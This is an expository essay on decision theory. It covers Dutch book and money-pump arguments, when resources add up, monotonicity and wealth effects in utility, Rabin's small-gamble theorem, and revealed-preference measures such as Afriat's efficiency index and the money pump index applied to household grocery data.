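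Armendt tries to defend the package principle without a full theory of utility. He argues that the natural reason for rejecting it, that two losses together are more than twice as bad as one, is already an objection to the argument's earlier assumption that people accept the same odds whatever the stake. If two $1 losses together are more than twice as bad as one, then a $2 loss on a single bet should be too. For example, the traveller who needs bus fare would risk $1 to win $6, but he wouldn't risk his last $2 to win $12 on the same roll. He refuses the package because he could lose $2, and he would refuse a single bet for the same reason.

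Armendt admits that this doesn't deal with packages worth more than their parts. Someone might pay more for one broad insurance policy than for two narrow ones that cover the same risks. He thinks such cases are less common. He also accepts that the money pump is easier for Schick to attack than the Dutch book, because the trades in a money pump happen one after another, while the Dutch book is about the beliefs someone holds at a single time.

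According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Armendt's reading still presumes that values are additive, which goes beyond having degrees of confidence in propositions. That objection is fair, but Armendt's argument suggests when the presumption is safe. If the stakes are small compared with what the person owns, losing twice will be about twice as bad as losing once. De Finetti limited the stakes for this kind of reason, although Ramsey had already noticed that people may not bother with very small stakes. Small stakes also don't resolve Hájek's example about his wife.

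### What makes length additive

Wentworth compared money to a literal measuring stick, and measurement theory has a precise account of why lengths add. We need a set of rods and two things to do with them. We can put two rods side by side to see which is longer, and we can lay them end to end to make a longer one. Write a∘b for rod a followed by rod b. The main conditions are:

- We can compare any two rods, and the comparisons are transitive.
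- Grouping makes no difference: (a∘b)∘c is as long as a∘(b∘c).
- Joining respects the order: a is at least as long as b exactly when a∘c is at least as long as b∘c, for any rod c.
- Joining always makes a longer rod: a∘b is longer than a.
- Small differences add up. If a is longer than b, then enough copies of a followed by c will reach at least as far as the same number of copies of b followed by d, however much longer d is than c.

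Otto Hölder proved an early theorem of this kind in 1901, and Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky gave the standard modern treatment in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). If the conditions hold, we can give every rod a number so that longer rods have larger numbers and the number for a∘b is the sum of the numbers for a and b. Only the unit is arbitrary. This result is stronger than the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which leaves the zero point of utility arbitrary as well.

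The numbers come from counting copies. If ten copies of a rod reach further than 37 copies of the unit rod but not as far as 38, the rod is between 3.7 and 3.8 units long. Using a hundred copies of the rod instead of ten gives one more decimal place.

Sums of money meet the conditions if we rank them by amount and combine them by pooling. To test value the same way, we can rank goods by what someone prefers and combine them by letting that person own both. A farmer may prefer a sow to a boar, but if he already has a sow, he may prefer a boar to a second sow. Adding a sow to both sides has reversed the order, so combining goods doesn't always preserve their ranking. No set of numbers for the animals can make their values add, because the first preference requires the sow to have the higher number and the second requires the boar to.

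Additivity depends on how we combine things as well as on what they are. If we join a 3-metre rod and a 4-metre rod at right angles, the straight line between their free ends is 5 metres long, not 7.

### A resource that doesn't add

Bamber asks what happens to the Dutch book when the tickets pay out in a resource with its own combining rule. Suppose 0.70 and 0.10 of the resource combine to make 0.85. The believer in the Tennessee example reaches step 5 holding 0.70 and 0.10. The broker combines them into 0.85, so the believer has lost nothing, and the same beliefs are now coherent.

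He writes x⊕y for the result of combining amounts x and y. He requires that ⊕ be continuous, that order and grouping make no difference, that adding nothing changes nothing, and that adding more gives a larger result. Using a theorem by the mathematician János Aczél, he shows that every such rule has the form

x ⊕ y = f⁻¹[f(x) + f(y)],

where f is an increasing function with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. In other words, we convert each amount with f, add, and convert back. Each rule has exactly one such f. Ordinary addition has f(x) = x, and joining rods at right angles has f(x) = x². With f(x) = √x, two amounts of 1 combine to make 4. For the Tennessee believer, f(x) = x^0.87 works almost perfectly, since it combines 0.70 and 0.10 into 0.84996.

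Bamber's main theorem says that a person can't lose any of the resource through a series of permitted trades if and only if two things are true:

- Their belief in a certain truth is 1, their belief in an impossibility is 0, and if A and B can't both be true, their belief in "A or B" is their belief in A ⊕ their belief in B.
- If they believe A to degree b, they value a ticket that pays x if A is true at f⁻¹[f(b) × f(x)].

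With money, the second condition means the ticket is worth b times x, so someone who pays 70 cents for a $1 ticket should pay $7 for a $10 one. Most versions of the Dutch book argument assume this, but Bamber proves that coherence requires it.

Bamber's proof doesn't avoid Schick's objection. The broker may replace one ticket in a pair with anything the owner values equally on its own, and never asks the owner to compare pairs. An owner who cares what else they are holding could reasonably reject such a trade. Bamber drops the assumption that amounts add, but still assumes that a ticket is worth the same whatever else the owner holds.

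He concludes that the usual Dutch book argument is overstated, because it requires beliefs to be additive only where the resource is additive. Wakker (2002) had adapted de Finetti's principle to non-additive probabilities differently, by keeping the payments in units of utility and changing the principle itself.

### Choosing the right scale

Bamber's clearest example is a farmer who stores fuel in spherical tanks and describes each tank by its diameter. Volume goes with the cube of diameter, so f(x) = x³. The fuel from a 3-metre tank and a 4-metre tank fills a tank of

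(3³ + 4³)^(1/3) = 91^(1/3) ≈ 4.5 metres.

The volumes add in the usual way, so 14.1 and 33.5 cubic metres make 47.6. Fuel is an ordinary additive resource that the farmer has measured on an awkward scale.

This makes Bamber's conclusion about belief less surprising. Suppose the farmer values fuel in proportion to its volume and thinks a coin is equally likely to land heads or tails. A ticket that pays a full 1-metre tank on heads is worth half that much fuel, which would fill a tank about 0.79 metres across. By Bamber's definition, the farmer believes in heads to degree 0.79 and in tails to degree 0.79. These add up to more than 1, but if we cube them we get 0.5 and 0.5. Similarly, if we apply f to the degrees of belief of anyone who is coherent under Bamber's theory, ⊕ becomes ordinary addition and the results obey the laws of probability, so the non-additive beliefs are ordinary probabilities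 on another scale.

Bamber points out that we can rewrite any of his combining rules in terms of any other, so addition isn't mathematically special. This hardly matters for a measuring stick, as long as amounts add on some scale that the observer can find.

Using the wrong scale can lead to serious mistakes. Suppose the farmer pays a tank of fuel 3 metres in diameter for one thing and a 4-metre tank for another. An observer who adds the diameters will think the farmer paid a 7-metre tank, which holds nearly four times as much fuel as the farmer really paid. If someone else sells both things for a 5-metre tank, the observer will think the farmer wasted fuel by not buying there, even though a 5-metre tank holds more fuel than the farmer paid.

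The observer could avoid this by treating the tanks like rods. Eight 1-metre tanks fill a 2-metre tank, and 27 of them fill a 3-metre one. If the observer labels each tank with the number of 1-metre tanks that would fill it, the labels add. The observer can do this without knowing anything about the farmer's preferences.

In another of Bamber's examples, however, the combining rule depends on taste. A wine merchant rates bottles for quality and combines the ratings of two bottles by finding the rating of a single bottle that would be as enjoyable as both together. A second merchant with different tastes will use a different rule, so a customer's beliefs may be coherent under one merchant's rule and incoherent under the other's. Bamber concludes that we can't call beliefs coherent until we specify a combining rule. The example also shows that wine ratings would make a poor measuring stick,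 because we would need to know how much someone enjoys wine before we could say how much they had spent.

### Tools and knowledge

Some things don't add on any scale. Suppose a second copy of something contributes nothing, so that x⊕x = x. An additive scale f would need f(x) + f(x) = f(x), so f(x) would be zero for every x.

Bamber requires that adding more of a resource give a larger result. Two items on Bamber's list of resources that someone might want, hints for a computer game and offers of full-time jobs, can break this condition. Hearing the same hint twice is no better than hearing it once. Someone who can take only one job may care only about their best offer, in which case improving the worse of two offers changes nothing.

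Pieces of knowledge sometimes add up. Three digits of a safe's combination and the other three make six, even though neither half opens the safe alone. But opening the safe doesn't use up the digits, and the owner can tell someone else the combination without forgetting it.

Tools are similar, because a carpenter can use the same screwdriver for two jobs without having less of it afterward. A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested reserving the word "resource" for things we use up, like dollars or fuel cells, and putting screwdrivers and light switches in a different category, though nearly all tools wear out eventually.

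We can sometimes measure the use of a tool with an additive quantity, such as hours. Hours on a lathe add up, and a workshop can charge for them. But an hour of use requires giving something up only if somebody else wanted the lathe or the user had something better to do. If the lathe would have stood idle, the number of hours is a poor measure of what the user gave up.

Another commenter described a person who understands the world so well that they could easily raise money and find collaborators, but who hasn't yet acquired any resources. This understanding may be worth more to them than any sum of money, but it can't replace money in a money pump. If the pizza agent tells us a recipe in exchange for each upgrade, then after three upgrades it has its anchovy pizza back and still knows all three recipes, so it has lost nothing unless it wanted to keep them secret.

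## Monotonicity: when more of the resource is better, and by how much

Adding up an agent's payments shows how much it has spent. To call the spending a loss, we also need to know that the agent would rather have kept the money. Write u(x, m) for the agent's utility when the outcome is x and it holds m dollars. Money is monotonic if, for every outcome x,

u(x, m) > u(x, m′) whenever m > m′.

The condition compares situations that differ only in the amount of money, so it doesn't determine whether the agent prefers mushroom and $7 to anchovy and $10, or how much better off an extra dollar makes the agent.

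Monotonicity also rules nothing out if the outcomes are complete histories. A history includes how much money the agent has, so two situations with the same history x can't differ in money.

### Why "not worse" is too weak

One commenter on Wentworth's post proposed a weaker condition, that more money is never worse (≥ instead of >), because some agents have bounded utility functions. But a bounded function can keep rising forever. For example, 1 − 1/(1 + m) rises with every extra dollar but never reaches 1. The weaker condition is needed only for agents that reach a point where they have no use for more money.

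Satiation protects an agent with circular preferences for as long as it has more money than it can use. Suppose the pizza agent has $1,000,000 and can't use more than $100 of it. A trip round the toppings leaves it with $999,997, which is just as good for it. Further trades make it worse off only after 333,300 round trips, when it is down to its last $100.

The weaker condition also allows the constant utility function, which fits any record of what a consumer buys (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*). That survey starts from a 1967 theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat, which shows what changes once we rule that function out.

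Afriat's data list the prices on each shopping trip and the bundle of goods the shopper bought. If another bundle would have cost the same, the shopper must like the chosen one at least as much. If the other bundle would have cost less, the shopper must like the chosen one strictly more, because the leftover money would have bought a little more of every good. Afriat proved that some strictly increasing utility function fits the data if and only if no cycle of these comparisons includes a strict one.

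The theorem requires slightly less than strict monotonicity. It assumes only that close to every bundle there is another that the shopper prefers, which rules out satiation. Any list of purchases that fits such preferences also fits a utility function that is strictly increasing and concave, meaning that it rises no faster as amounts grow. So a list can't refute diminishing returns unless it also refutes the assumption that the shopper is never satiated.

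### When a smaller balance isn't a loss

An agent can have a use for every dollar and still be happy to part with some. For example, a regular customer who wants the local pizzeria to survive might pay $1 for each of three swaps, end up with the anchovy pizza they started with, and be pleased that the pizzeria has $3 more. An observer who counts only toppings and the customer's money would conclude that the customer wasted $3.

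We can fix this by including the pizzeria's takings in the outcome. But every addition of this kind gives us another way to explain a cycle away, so we should test each one. If the customer makes the same trades when the fees go to a stranger, concern for the pizzeria isn't the explanation.

Some people care about how their wealth compares with their neighbours'. Shermer (2008), in *Why People Believe Weird Things About Money*, asks readers whether they would rather earn $50,000 a year while others make $25,000, or $100,000 while others make $250,000, with the same prices in both cases. Someone who picks the first gives up $50,000 a year. If we record only their salary, they seem to have wasted that money, but they may think it bought them higher standing.

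Someone who cares only about how their money compares with other people's still prefers more of it when everyone else's stays the same, so a money pump aimed at them alone still works, but it can fail when everybody pays. Suppose the residents of a village care only about the gap between their own savings and the village average, and a seller leads each of them through a cycle of topping trades that costs $3 in total. Everyone is $3 poorer, but the gaps are unchanged, so by their own standards the villagers have lost nothing.

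According to *The (Relative and Absolute) Subjective Value of Money*, people judge sums against standards they come up with at the time, which might not involve other people, and how they feel about a gain or loss depends surprisingly little on its absolute size. This is a claim about feelings, and someone could feel much the same about winning $900 and $1,000 while always choosing the $1,000. But if it extends to choices, it casts doubt on the idea of a single scale for money.

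It also matters who holds the resource. A general wants more fuel for their own tanks and less for the enemy's, so "more fuel is better" is false if we count all the fuel on the battlefield. A commenter on Wentworth's post raised this problem and suggested counting only resources under the agent's control, which leaves open what "control" means in an unfamiliar system. The problem doesn't arise in the pizza story because the agent's dollars are in its own account.

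### Does utility have to be linear in money?

Commenters on the post also disagreed about how utility should depend on the amount of the resource. One thought that a measuring stick's utility to the agent had to be proportional to its amount, so that twice as much would be twice as good. He worried that people might have no measuring stick, since an extra unit of almost anything they want is worth less to them the more they already have. Another replied that having more only needs to be no worse than having less, and that if we know how utility grows with the amount, we can correct for it. A third said that each extra dollar has to be worth something, but can be worth less than the last.

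Strict monotonicity is enough if we only want to show that an agent has wasted something. Deb, Kitamura and colleagues (2018), in *Revealed Price Preference*, prove a general result of this kind for shoppers who decide how much to spend as well as what to buy. They assume that a shopper's utility U(x, −e) rises with the goods x and falls with spending e, because money left over has other uses.

Deb and colleagues compare prices. If the goods someone bought on Tuesday would have cost less on Monday, that person is better off with Monday's prices, since they could have bought the same goods and kept the difference. Deb and colleagues show that a utility function of the assumed form fits a set of purchases if and only if these preferences over prices never form a cycle in which at least one preference is strict.

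For example, suppose fresh produce costs $2 a unit on Monday and pizza costs $1, and on Tuesday the prices are the other way round. A shopper buys three units of produce and one pizza on Monday, then one unit of produce and three pizzas on Tuesday. They spend $7 each day, but each day's shopping would have cost $5 on the other day. Write M for Monday's goods and T for Tuesday's. On Monday the shopper could have bought T for $5, and on Tuesday they could have bought M for $5, so

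U(M, −7) ≥ U(T, −5) > U(T, −7) ≥ U(M, −5) > U(M, −7),

which is impossible. The strict steps use only the fact that spending $5 is better than spending $7 on the same goods. The extra $2 could be worth a lot or very little.

Deb and colleagues found support for their model in household spending surveys from Canada and the UK. The surveys covered different households in each period, so the test applies to whole populations and doesn't show that any particular household is consistent. Deb and colleagues also warn that the model is reasonable only while the shopper's circumstances are stable. Someone who inherits a fortune between two shopping trips may feel differently about spending.

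Measuring how much an agent prefers one outcome to another is harder. Suppose p is the most it would pay to move from A to B. Then

u(B, m − p) = u(A, m).

If utility is quasi-linear, so that u(x, m) = v(x) + m, the m cancels and p = v(B) − v(A). The payment is the difference in value, measured in dollars, and does not depend on the agent's wealth. Economists call this having no wealth effects. Deb and colleagues treat quasi-linear utility as a special case of their model. We can test for it by comparing the most the agent would pay for the same upgrade at two levels of wealth.

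### An example with logarithmic utility

Most people would fail that test for anything expensive. A simple function with wealth effects is

u(x, m) = ln(m) + v(x),

where ln is the natural logarithm. In *The Equilibrium Existence Duality* (2020), functions of this type go by the name quasilogarithmic. With this function, the value of an extra dollar is roughly 1/m, so it halves when the agent's wealth doubles.

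Let d be the value of an upgrade, v(B) − v(A). The most the agent would pay for it solves ln(m − p) + d = ln(m), which gives

p = m(1 − e^(−d)).

If the upgrade adds 0.1 to the agent's utility, the agent will pay about 9.5% of its wealth for it. That is $95.16 if it has $1,000 and $9,516 if it has $100,000. The utility gain is the same in both cases, but the richer agent pays a hundred times as much.

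Suppose the agent with $1,000 buys one upgrade worth 0.1 and then another worth 0.1, paying the most it is willing to each time. It pays $95.16 for the first. That leaves $904.84, so it will pay only $86.11 for the second. The total is $181.27, the same as it would have paid for a single upgrade worth 0.2. If we had asked about each upgrade separately while it still had $1,000, the two prices would have totaled about $190, so the package principle fails even though the agent is consistent.

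An observer who took money to be linear would conclude that the second upgrade was worth nearly 10% less than the first. Someone who knew the curve could use

d = −ln(1 − p/m)

and get 0.1 both times. The correction can even reverse a comparison. If the agent pays $500 for one thing when it has $100,000, and $50 for another when it has $1,000, the cheaper purchase is worth about ten times as much to it.

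Wealth effects can also make an agent's buying and selling prices differ, which can look inconsistent. The agent would pay at most $95.16 for the upgrade if it had $1,000, but would want at least $105.17 to give it up if it had $1,000 and already owned it. Nobody can make money from the gap, because after buying the upgrade for $95.16 the agent has $904.84, and at that level of wealth it would sell the upgrade for $95.16.

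For small payments, the curve hardly matters. An upgrade worth 0.001 costs the agent with $1,000 just under a dollar, and ten in a row cost $9.95, compared with $10 if money were treated as linear. So in the pizza story, an agent with $1,000 could have strongly curved utility and still pay almost the same for the third upgrade as it would have paid for that upgrade at the start.

The logarithmic example also shows that linearity was the wrong thing to argue about. When there is no risk, only the ranking of options matters, and this function gives the same ranking as u:

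w(x, m) = m × e^(v(x)).

For any given outcome, this is linear in money, since twice as much money gives twice the utility. Yet it leads to exactly the same payments as before, including $95.16 from the agent with $1,000. The payments depend on wealth because an extra dollar is worth more with a better outcome. Quasi-linearity is a stronger condition than linearity because it requires an extra dollar to add the same amount to utility whatever the outcome.

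### Gambles and the curve of utility

The functions u and w lead to different choices when there is risk. We can see this from a gamble's certainty equivalent, which is the sure sum that the agent finds as good as the gamble. Suppose we offer an agent with $1,000 an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, for an average gain of $5. If the agent maximises the expected value of w, its certainty equivalent is $5, so it accepts the gamble.

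For an agent that maximises the expected value of u, the certainty equivalent of ending with either $900 or $1,110 is

√(900 × 1,110) ≈ $999.50.

Accepting the gamble is as bad as losing 50 cents, so the agent refuses. It would accept if it had more than $1,100. With $100,000, it would find the gamble as good as a sure $4.94, close to the full $5.

An observer could therefore learn the curve from choices between gambles. If someone is indifferent between a salary of $50,000 and an even chance of $25,000 or $100,000, their preference fits a logarithmic curve. But this method assumes that people refuse gambles because of how their utility depends on their total wealth. The economist Matthew Rabin criticized that assumption in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000).

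Rabin considers someone who maximises expected utility and whose utility of wealth is increasing and concave. Suppose that, at every level of wealth, this person would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. Rabin proves that they would also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. We can see most of the reason in four steps. Let L be the utility they would lose by losing $100 now.

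1. They refuse the gamble, so gaining $110 adds at most L.
2. If they were $110 richer, they would refuse again, so a second $110 adds no more than the last $100 of the first $110. By concavity, that $100 accounts for at most 100/110 of what the first $110 adds. The second $110 therefore adds at most (10/11)L.
3. A third $110 adds at most (10/11)²L, and so on. However much they win, the total gain is less than L(1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11L.
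4. Losing $1,100 means losing $100 eleven times, and each loss hurts at least as much as the one before. It costs at least 11L in total.

So they would refuse to risk $1,100 for any prize. They would also refuse to risk $1,000 for any prize, because they would refuse the original gamble even if they were poorer. Each further $100 loss therefore lowers their utility by more than the last, and ten such losses lower it by at least 14L in total.

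The result doesn't depend on what people would do with unlimited wealth. Someone who refuses the small gamble at every level of wealth below $300,000 would, with $290,000, also refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or gaining $12,000,000, which hardly anyone would turn down.

This supports treating utility as linear in money when the stakes are small, but only for an agent that maximises expected utility over its total wealth. If such an agent has an at all reasonable attitude to large gambles and isn't very poor, its utility must be nearly linear over a range of about $100. People often refuse favourable gambles of that size, and the curvature of their utility of wealth can't plausibly be the reason. If we inferred the curvature from those refusals, we would badly misjudge what they would pay for anything expensive.

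### Replies to Rabin

It's a strong premise that someone would refuse the small gamble at every level of wealth, or even at every level below $300,000. Palacios-Huerta and Serrano (2006), in *Rejecting small gambles under expected utility*, calculated how much risk aversion this requires and found that the absurd conclusions follow only from levels higher than empirical estimates. The logarithmic agent is consistent with this finding, since it refuses the small gamble only when it has less than $1,100 and behaves sensibly towards large gambles.

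But rich people refuse small gambles too. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of clients of a US bank with median wealth above $10 million, in which 71% turned down a hypothetical even chance of losing $500 or gaining $550. A logarithmic agent would take that gamble if it had more than $5,500. An agent with $10 million would refuse it only if its utility curved about 1,800 times as sharply at that level of wealth as the logarithm does. The clients may have answered carelessly because no money was at stake, but Palacios-Huerta and Serrano's reply seems to make the refusals harder to explain with expected utility.

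Cox and Sadiraj (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory*, argue that Rabin's theorem applies only if the prizes are levels of total wealth. The axioms of expected utility don't require this, so the prizes could instead be gains and losses, as economists often assume when they model auctions. In one of their examples, the utility of a gain or loss of y dollars is √(200 + y) − √200 for amounts up to $100 either way, and is linear beyond that in each direction. Someone with this function refuses to risk $100 to gain $110, whatever their wealth, but will risk $1,000 to gain $1,700, which is reasonable.

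This defence of the axioms works, but it makes money a worse measuring stick. With Cox and Sadiraj's function, losing $100 at once lowers utility by 4.14 units, while losing $50 twice lowers it by only 3.79 in total if the person assesses each loss as it comes, even though the final amount of money is the same. We can no longer write utility as u(x, m), because it also depends on how the losses were divided up. Some decision theorists consider this a major departure from expected utility, although Cox and Sadiraj don't.

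Mu and colleagues reach a conclusion about small stakes without assuming expected utility. They assume only that the agent cares about the probabilities of ending up with different amounts of money, and prefers more money to less. The agent's wealth is already uncertain before anyone offers it a gamble, perhaps because the agent owns shares.

Suppose the agent is offered a gamble that either loses $100 or gains $110, and has some target for its final wealth, such as $90,000. Winning lets it reach the target if it would otherwise have fallen short by $110 or less, while losing makes it miss the target if it would otherwise have exceeded it by less than $100. If the agent's wealth without the gamble is uncertain enough, it is more likely to be within $110 below the target than within $100 above it, so accepting improves the agent's chances of reaching the target. When this is true for every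 target, any agent that prefers more money should accept.

How much uncertainty this takes depends on the shape of the distribution. For a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and fairly thick tails, a standard deviation of $1,557 is enough. If wealth follows a normal distribution with a mean of $100,000 and can't fall below zero, the standard deviation needed is $10,498. By comparison, Mu and colleagues put the standard deviation for an investor with $100,000 in a US index fund at about $1,000 over a day and $15,000 over a year.

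So an investor who thinks about the year as a whole should treat a gamble of this size almost as if utility were linear in money, simply because more money is better. Mu and colleagues conclude that people who refuse the gamble must either violate this preference for more money or assess the gamble separately from their other risks, which economists call narrow framing. Narrow framing seems much more likely, since few people would choose less money if they saw the totals side by side. To learn what such people value, an observer would do better to use small sure payments than to infer a utility curve from the gambles they refuse.

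## From payments to a utility function, and how far real choosers depart from it

A record of small, guaranteed payments is enough to build a utility function if the payments are consistent with one another. The derivation assumes quasi-linear utility, meaning that an agent with outcome x and m dollars has utility u(x) + m.

### Payments as constraints

Suppose the agent pays p dollars to move from outcome x to outcome y. It must like y with p dollars less at least as much as x, so

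u(y) − u(x) ≥ p.

If the agent receives money for moving, p is negative. Refusals also constrain the utility function. If the agent has x and refuses to pay q dollars to switch to y, then u(x) − u(y) ≥ −q. Accepting q dollars to move from y to x would give the same inequality.

Given a finite list of these constraints, some utility function satisfies them all if and only if no cycle of moves has a positive total payment.

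No utility function can satisfy all the constraints around a positive cycle. If we add them up, each outcome's utility appears on the left once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the left side is zero. The right side is the total payment, and zero can't be greater than or equal to a positive number.

To show that there is no other obstacle, we construct the utility function. We fix a starting outcome s and, for each outcome x, let u(x) be the largest total payment along any chain of moves from s to x.

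1. There is a largest total. A chain may go round a cycle many times, but no cycle adds anything, so cutting the cycles out never lowers the total. Only finitely many chains remain.
2. The starting outcome gets u(s) = 0. The agent can stay there for nothing, and any chain that leaves s and returns is a cycle, so its total isn't positive.
3. Suppose the agent pays p to move from x to y. If we take the best chain to x and add this move, we get a chain to y with a total of u(x) + p. Since u(y) is the largest total for y, u(y) ≥ u(x) + p, as the constraint requires.

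If no chain from s reaches some outcome, we can instead start from an imaginary outcome with a free move to each real one. No move leads back to it, so adding it creates no new cycles.

Additivity lets us add up the payments, and monotonicity means that paying a positive total leaves the agent worse off. Quasi-linearity lets us combine payments that the agent made at different times, when it held different amounts of money.

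More than one utility function usually fits the recorded payments. The construction gives each outcome the lowest utility that fits the record when u(s) = 0, because any function that fits must be at least as high as the total along every chain from s to that outcome. Chains from an outcome back to s give an upper limit. If the agent would accept $3 to go from x back to s, then u(x) is at most 3. As we record more moves, the two limits get closer together.

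### The toppings again

Suppose an agent pays $1 to go from anchovy to pepperoni and $1 to go from pepperoni to mushroom. If anchovy has utility 0, then pepperoni has utility at least 1 and mushroom at least 2. The construction assigns the three pizzas utilities of 0, 1 and 2. If the agent also refuses to pay $1.20 for the first upgrade, pepperoni's utility is between 1 and 1.20.

Now suppose it would also go straight from mushroom back to anchovy if somebody gave it $1.50. Its ranking of the toppings is perfectly consistent, since it pays to move up and demands money to move down. But the total payment round the cycle is

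1 + 1 − 1.50 = 0.50,

so it loses 50 cents each time round. The two upgrades require mushroom to be worth at least $2 more than anchovy, while the last trade requires the difference to be no more than $1.50. Payments therefore constrain the differences between utilities as well as their order. The agent could stop the loss by demanding at least $2 for the return trip.

If we watch the agent make all three trades in a row, it has lost 50 cents whether or not its utility is quasi-linear. But suppose it makes each trade on a different day, starting with $10 each time. Then this ranking fits all three choices, and it always puts more money above less:

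(anchovy, $10) < (pepperoni, $9) < (pepperoni, $10) < (mushroom, $9) < (mushroom, $10) < (anchovy, $11.50).

The separate trades rule out quasi-linear utility, but some other utility functions that increase with money still fit them. An agent with this ranking has large wealth effects.

When an agent does pay to trade in a circle, an observer can look for evidence of Wentworth's two ways out, that its utility function isn't over toppings or that more money isn't better for it. If the agent picks up a stray dollar whatever is on its pizza, it probably wants more money. We could also offer to cancel the whole round and return the 50 cents, which an agent that valued the trading itself would refuse. Neither test is conclusive, because a utility function over histories can also include a preference for refusing refunds.

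### When selling prices are higher than buying prices

People usually ask for more to give something up than they would have paid to get it. In experiments that Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler reported in 1990, students who had just received a coffee mug typically asked about twice as much for it as other students would pay.

Wealth effects are far too small to explain this. If a student with $1,000 and logarithmic utility would pay at most $5 for a mug, they would sell it for about $5.03.

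Nobody can pump money out of a person with this sort of gap, because that would require the person to sell something for less than they paid. Someone who buys a mug for $2.50 and sells it for $5 makes $2.50, so no trader will offer them both deals.

But their refusals may still form a positive cycle. If someone won't buy a mug for $3, it is worth at most $3 to them. If they won't sell one for $4, it is worth at least $4. No quasi-linear utility function fits both refusals. The cost to them is a missed gain. Suppose this person owns a mug, and one trader offers $4 for it while another offers an identical mug for $3. If they consider each offer separately, they will refuse both, when accepting both would have left them with a mug and an extra dollar. (Another reading is that between the two prices they rank neither option above the other.)

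### Shopping as a series of payments

Shoppers' receipts contain the same kind of information as a series of offers to upgrade a pizza. On any trip, the shopper could have bought the basket from another trip instead. If today's basket costs $2 more than the other one would at today's prices, the shopper has in effect paid $2 to get today's basket rather than the other. In the earlier example of produce and pizza, the shopper spent $7 each day and could have bought the other day's basket for $5. That is a payment of $2 in each direction, or $4 for the full cycle, which the shopper could have saved by buying the same two baskets in the opposite order.

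Economists call a record with no positive cycles cyclically monotone. Jean-Charles Rochet gave a condition of this kind for quasi-linear utility in 1987. For shopping, a quasi-linear utility function fits a record of purchases if and only if the record is cyclically monotone. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) credits this result to Brown and Calsamiglia (2007).

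This is stricter than the condition in Afriat's theorem, which requires only some utility function that increases with the goods. Lanier and colleagues show the difference with a shopper who buys one unit each of two goods when they cost $1 each, and two units of each when they cost $2 each. The first basket costs $2 and the second $8, for a total of $10. If the shopper had bought the larger basket at the lower prices and the smaller one at the higher prices, each basket would have cost $4, saving $2 overall.

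Yet the shopper passes Afriat's test. On the first trip, the larger basket would have cost more than the shopper spent, so choosing the smaller one doesn't show that the shopper preferred it. An arbitrageur exploiting the pattern would lose $2 on the first trip and make $4 on the second, but a violation of Afriat's condition requires a cycle in which the arbitrageur doesn't lose money at any step.

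The goods might be festive food, which people buy more of at the end of the year even though it costs more then. In that case the shopper isn't making a mistake, and the money pump comes from assuming their tastes are the same all year.

Lanier and colleagues also show that the size of the pump measures the least utility the shopper could have given up, if that utility is quasi-linear. Any quasi-linear utility function gives a total, in dollars, for how far the shopper's purchases fall short of the best ones available. The smallest total that any continuous, increasing and concave function of this kind can give equals the most an arbitrageur could have extracted. So if the best possible pump takes $2, every such function implies that the shopper gave up at least $2 worth of utility.

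### How inconsistent are households?

Afriat's test gives only a pass or a fail, so a household that wastes a cent fails just like one that wastes half its budget. His efficiency index measures the size of the failure. Suppose we count a shopper as preferring the basket they bought to another only if the other would have cost at most a fraction e of what they spent. As we lower e, fewer comparisons count, and eventually the cycles disappear. The index is the largest e that leaves no cycles (strictly, the upper limit of the values that work), so a consistent shopper scores 1. The produce-and-pizza shopper scores 5/7, or about 0.71.

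Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) proposed another measure, the money pump index, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*. The index is the total payment around a cycle divided by what the shopper spent on the trips in that cycle. In the produce and pizza example, it is $4 divided by $14, or about 29%.

The two measures can disagree badly. In an example that Echenique and colleagues construct, with one of their quantities set to a particular value, a shopper makes three trips:

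- On the first, they spend 10 cents, and the second trip's goods would also have cost 10 cents.
- On the second, they spend 10 cents, and the third trip's goods would also have cost 10 cents.
- On the third, they spend $1, although the first trip's goods would have cost 1 cent.

The first two trips show that the shopper likes the first basket at least as much as the third, yet on the third trip they pay 99 cents more for the third basket than the first would have cost. The money pump index is 99 cents out of $1.20, or 82.5%. But the efficiency index is 1, the score for perfect consistency, because the first two comparisons are so weak that lowering e by any amount removes them and breaks the cycle.

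The economist Isaiah Andrews discusses both measures as possible tests for AI systems. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proves that exact ties like these have probability zero if a tester draws prices at random and the chooser spends the whole budget. Near-ties can still occur, and they would produce almost the same disagreement. A separate drawback of the money pump index is that it can jump when a purchase changes only slightly.

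Echenique and colleagues applied their index to checkout data from 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a large Midwestern city between June 1991 and June 1993. They grouped the purchases into 26 four-week periods, which gives 325 pairs of periods for each household. They found that 395 households were inconsistent between at least one pair of periods. Including cycles of three and four periods added only one more household.

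The losses were small. The median index was about 6%, or $12.80 for a household with the average monthly food bill of $213. The 6% covers only the periods that form a cycle, and the median household had two inconsistent pairs out of 325, so it does not mean that these families waste 6% of their food budget.

The households may not be wasting anything, because the price data contained errors. The researchers used shelf prices, but some customers paid less because they had coupons. When the researchers assumed random errors as large as the typical variation in coupon discounts, none of the observed losses was large enough to reject the hypothesis that the households were consistent. About 5% of the losses became significant only when the assumed errors were a fifth as large.

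Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that that test makes it hard to find anyone inconsistent. It also assumes that an extra dollar was worth the same to a household in every period compared. That assumption is reasonable for groceries, but it serves the same purpose as quasi-linearity.

As a check, they simulated households that divided the same budgets among the same goods at random. On average, only three or four of the 494 simulated households failed Afriat's test, compared with 396 of the real ones. They see this as a problem with using random behaviour as a benchmark, because random choices can look almost rational. It also means that the number of failures is a poor guide to how irrational the households were, and that the size of the losses is more informative.

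The resource here is dollars at the checkout. The till adds the amounts, so there is no need to test whether they add. The study assumed that leftover money was worth having, and that tastes for food didn't change or depend on what else the household bought. If a household failed the test, any of these assumptions could have been wrong. As a partial check for changing tastes, the researchers looked for larger losses when they compared ice cream purchases between summer and other seasons, and found none. The average index was 1.52% between summer and winter, and 2.16% between winter and spring.

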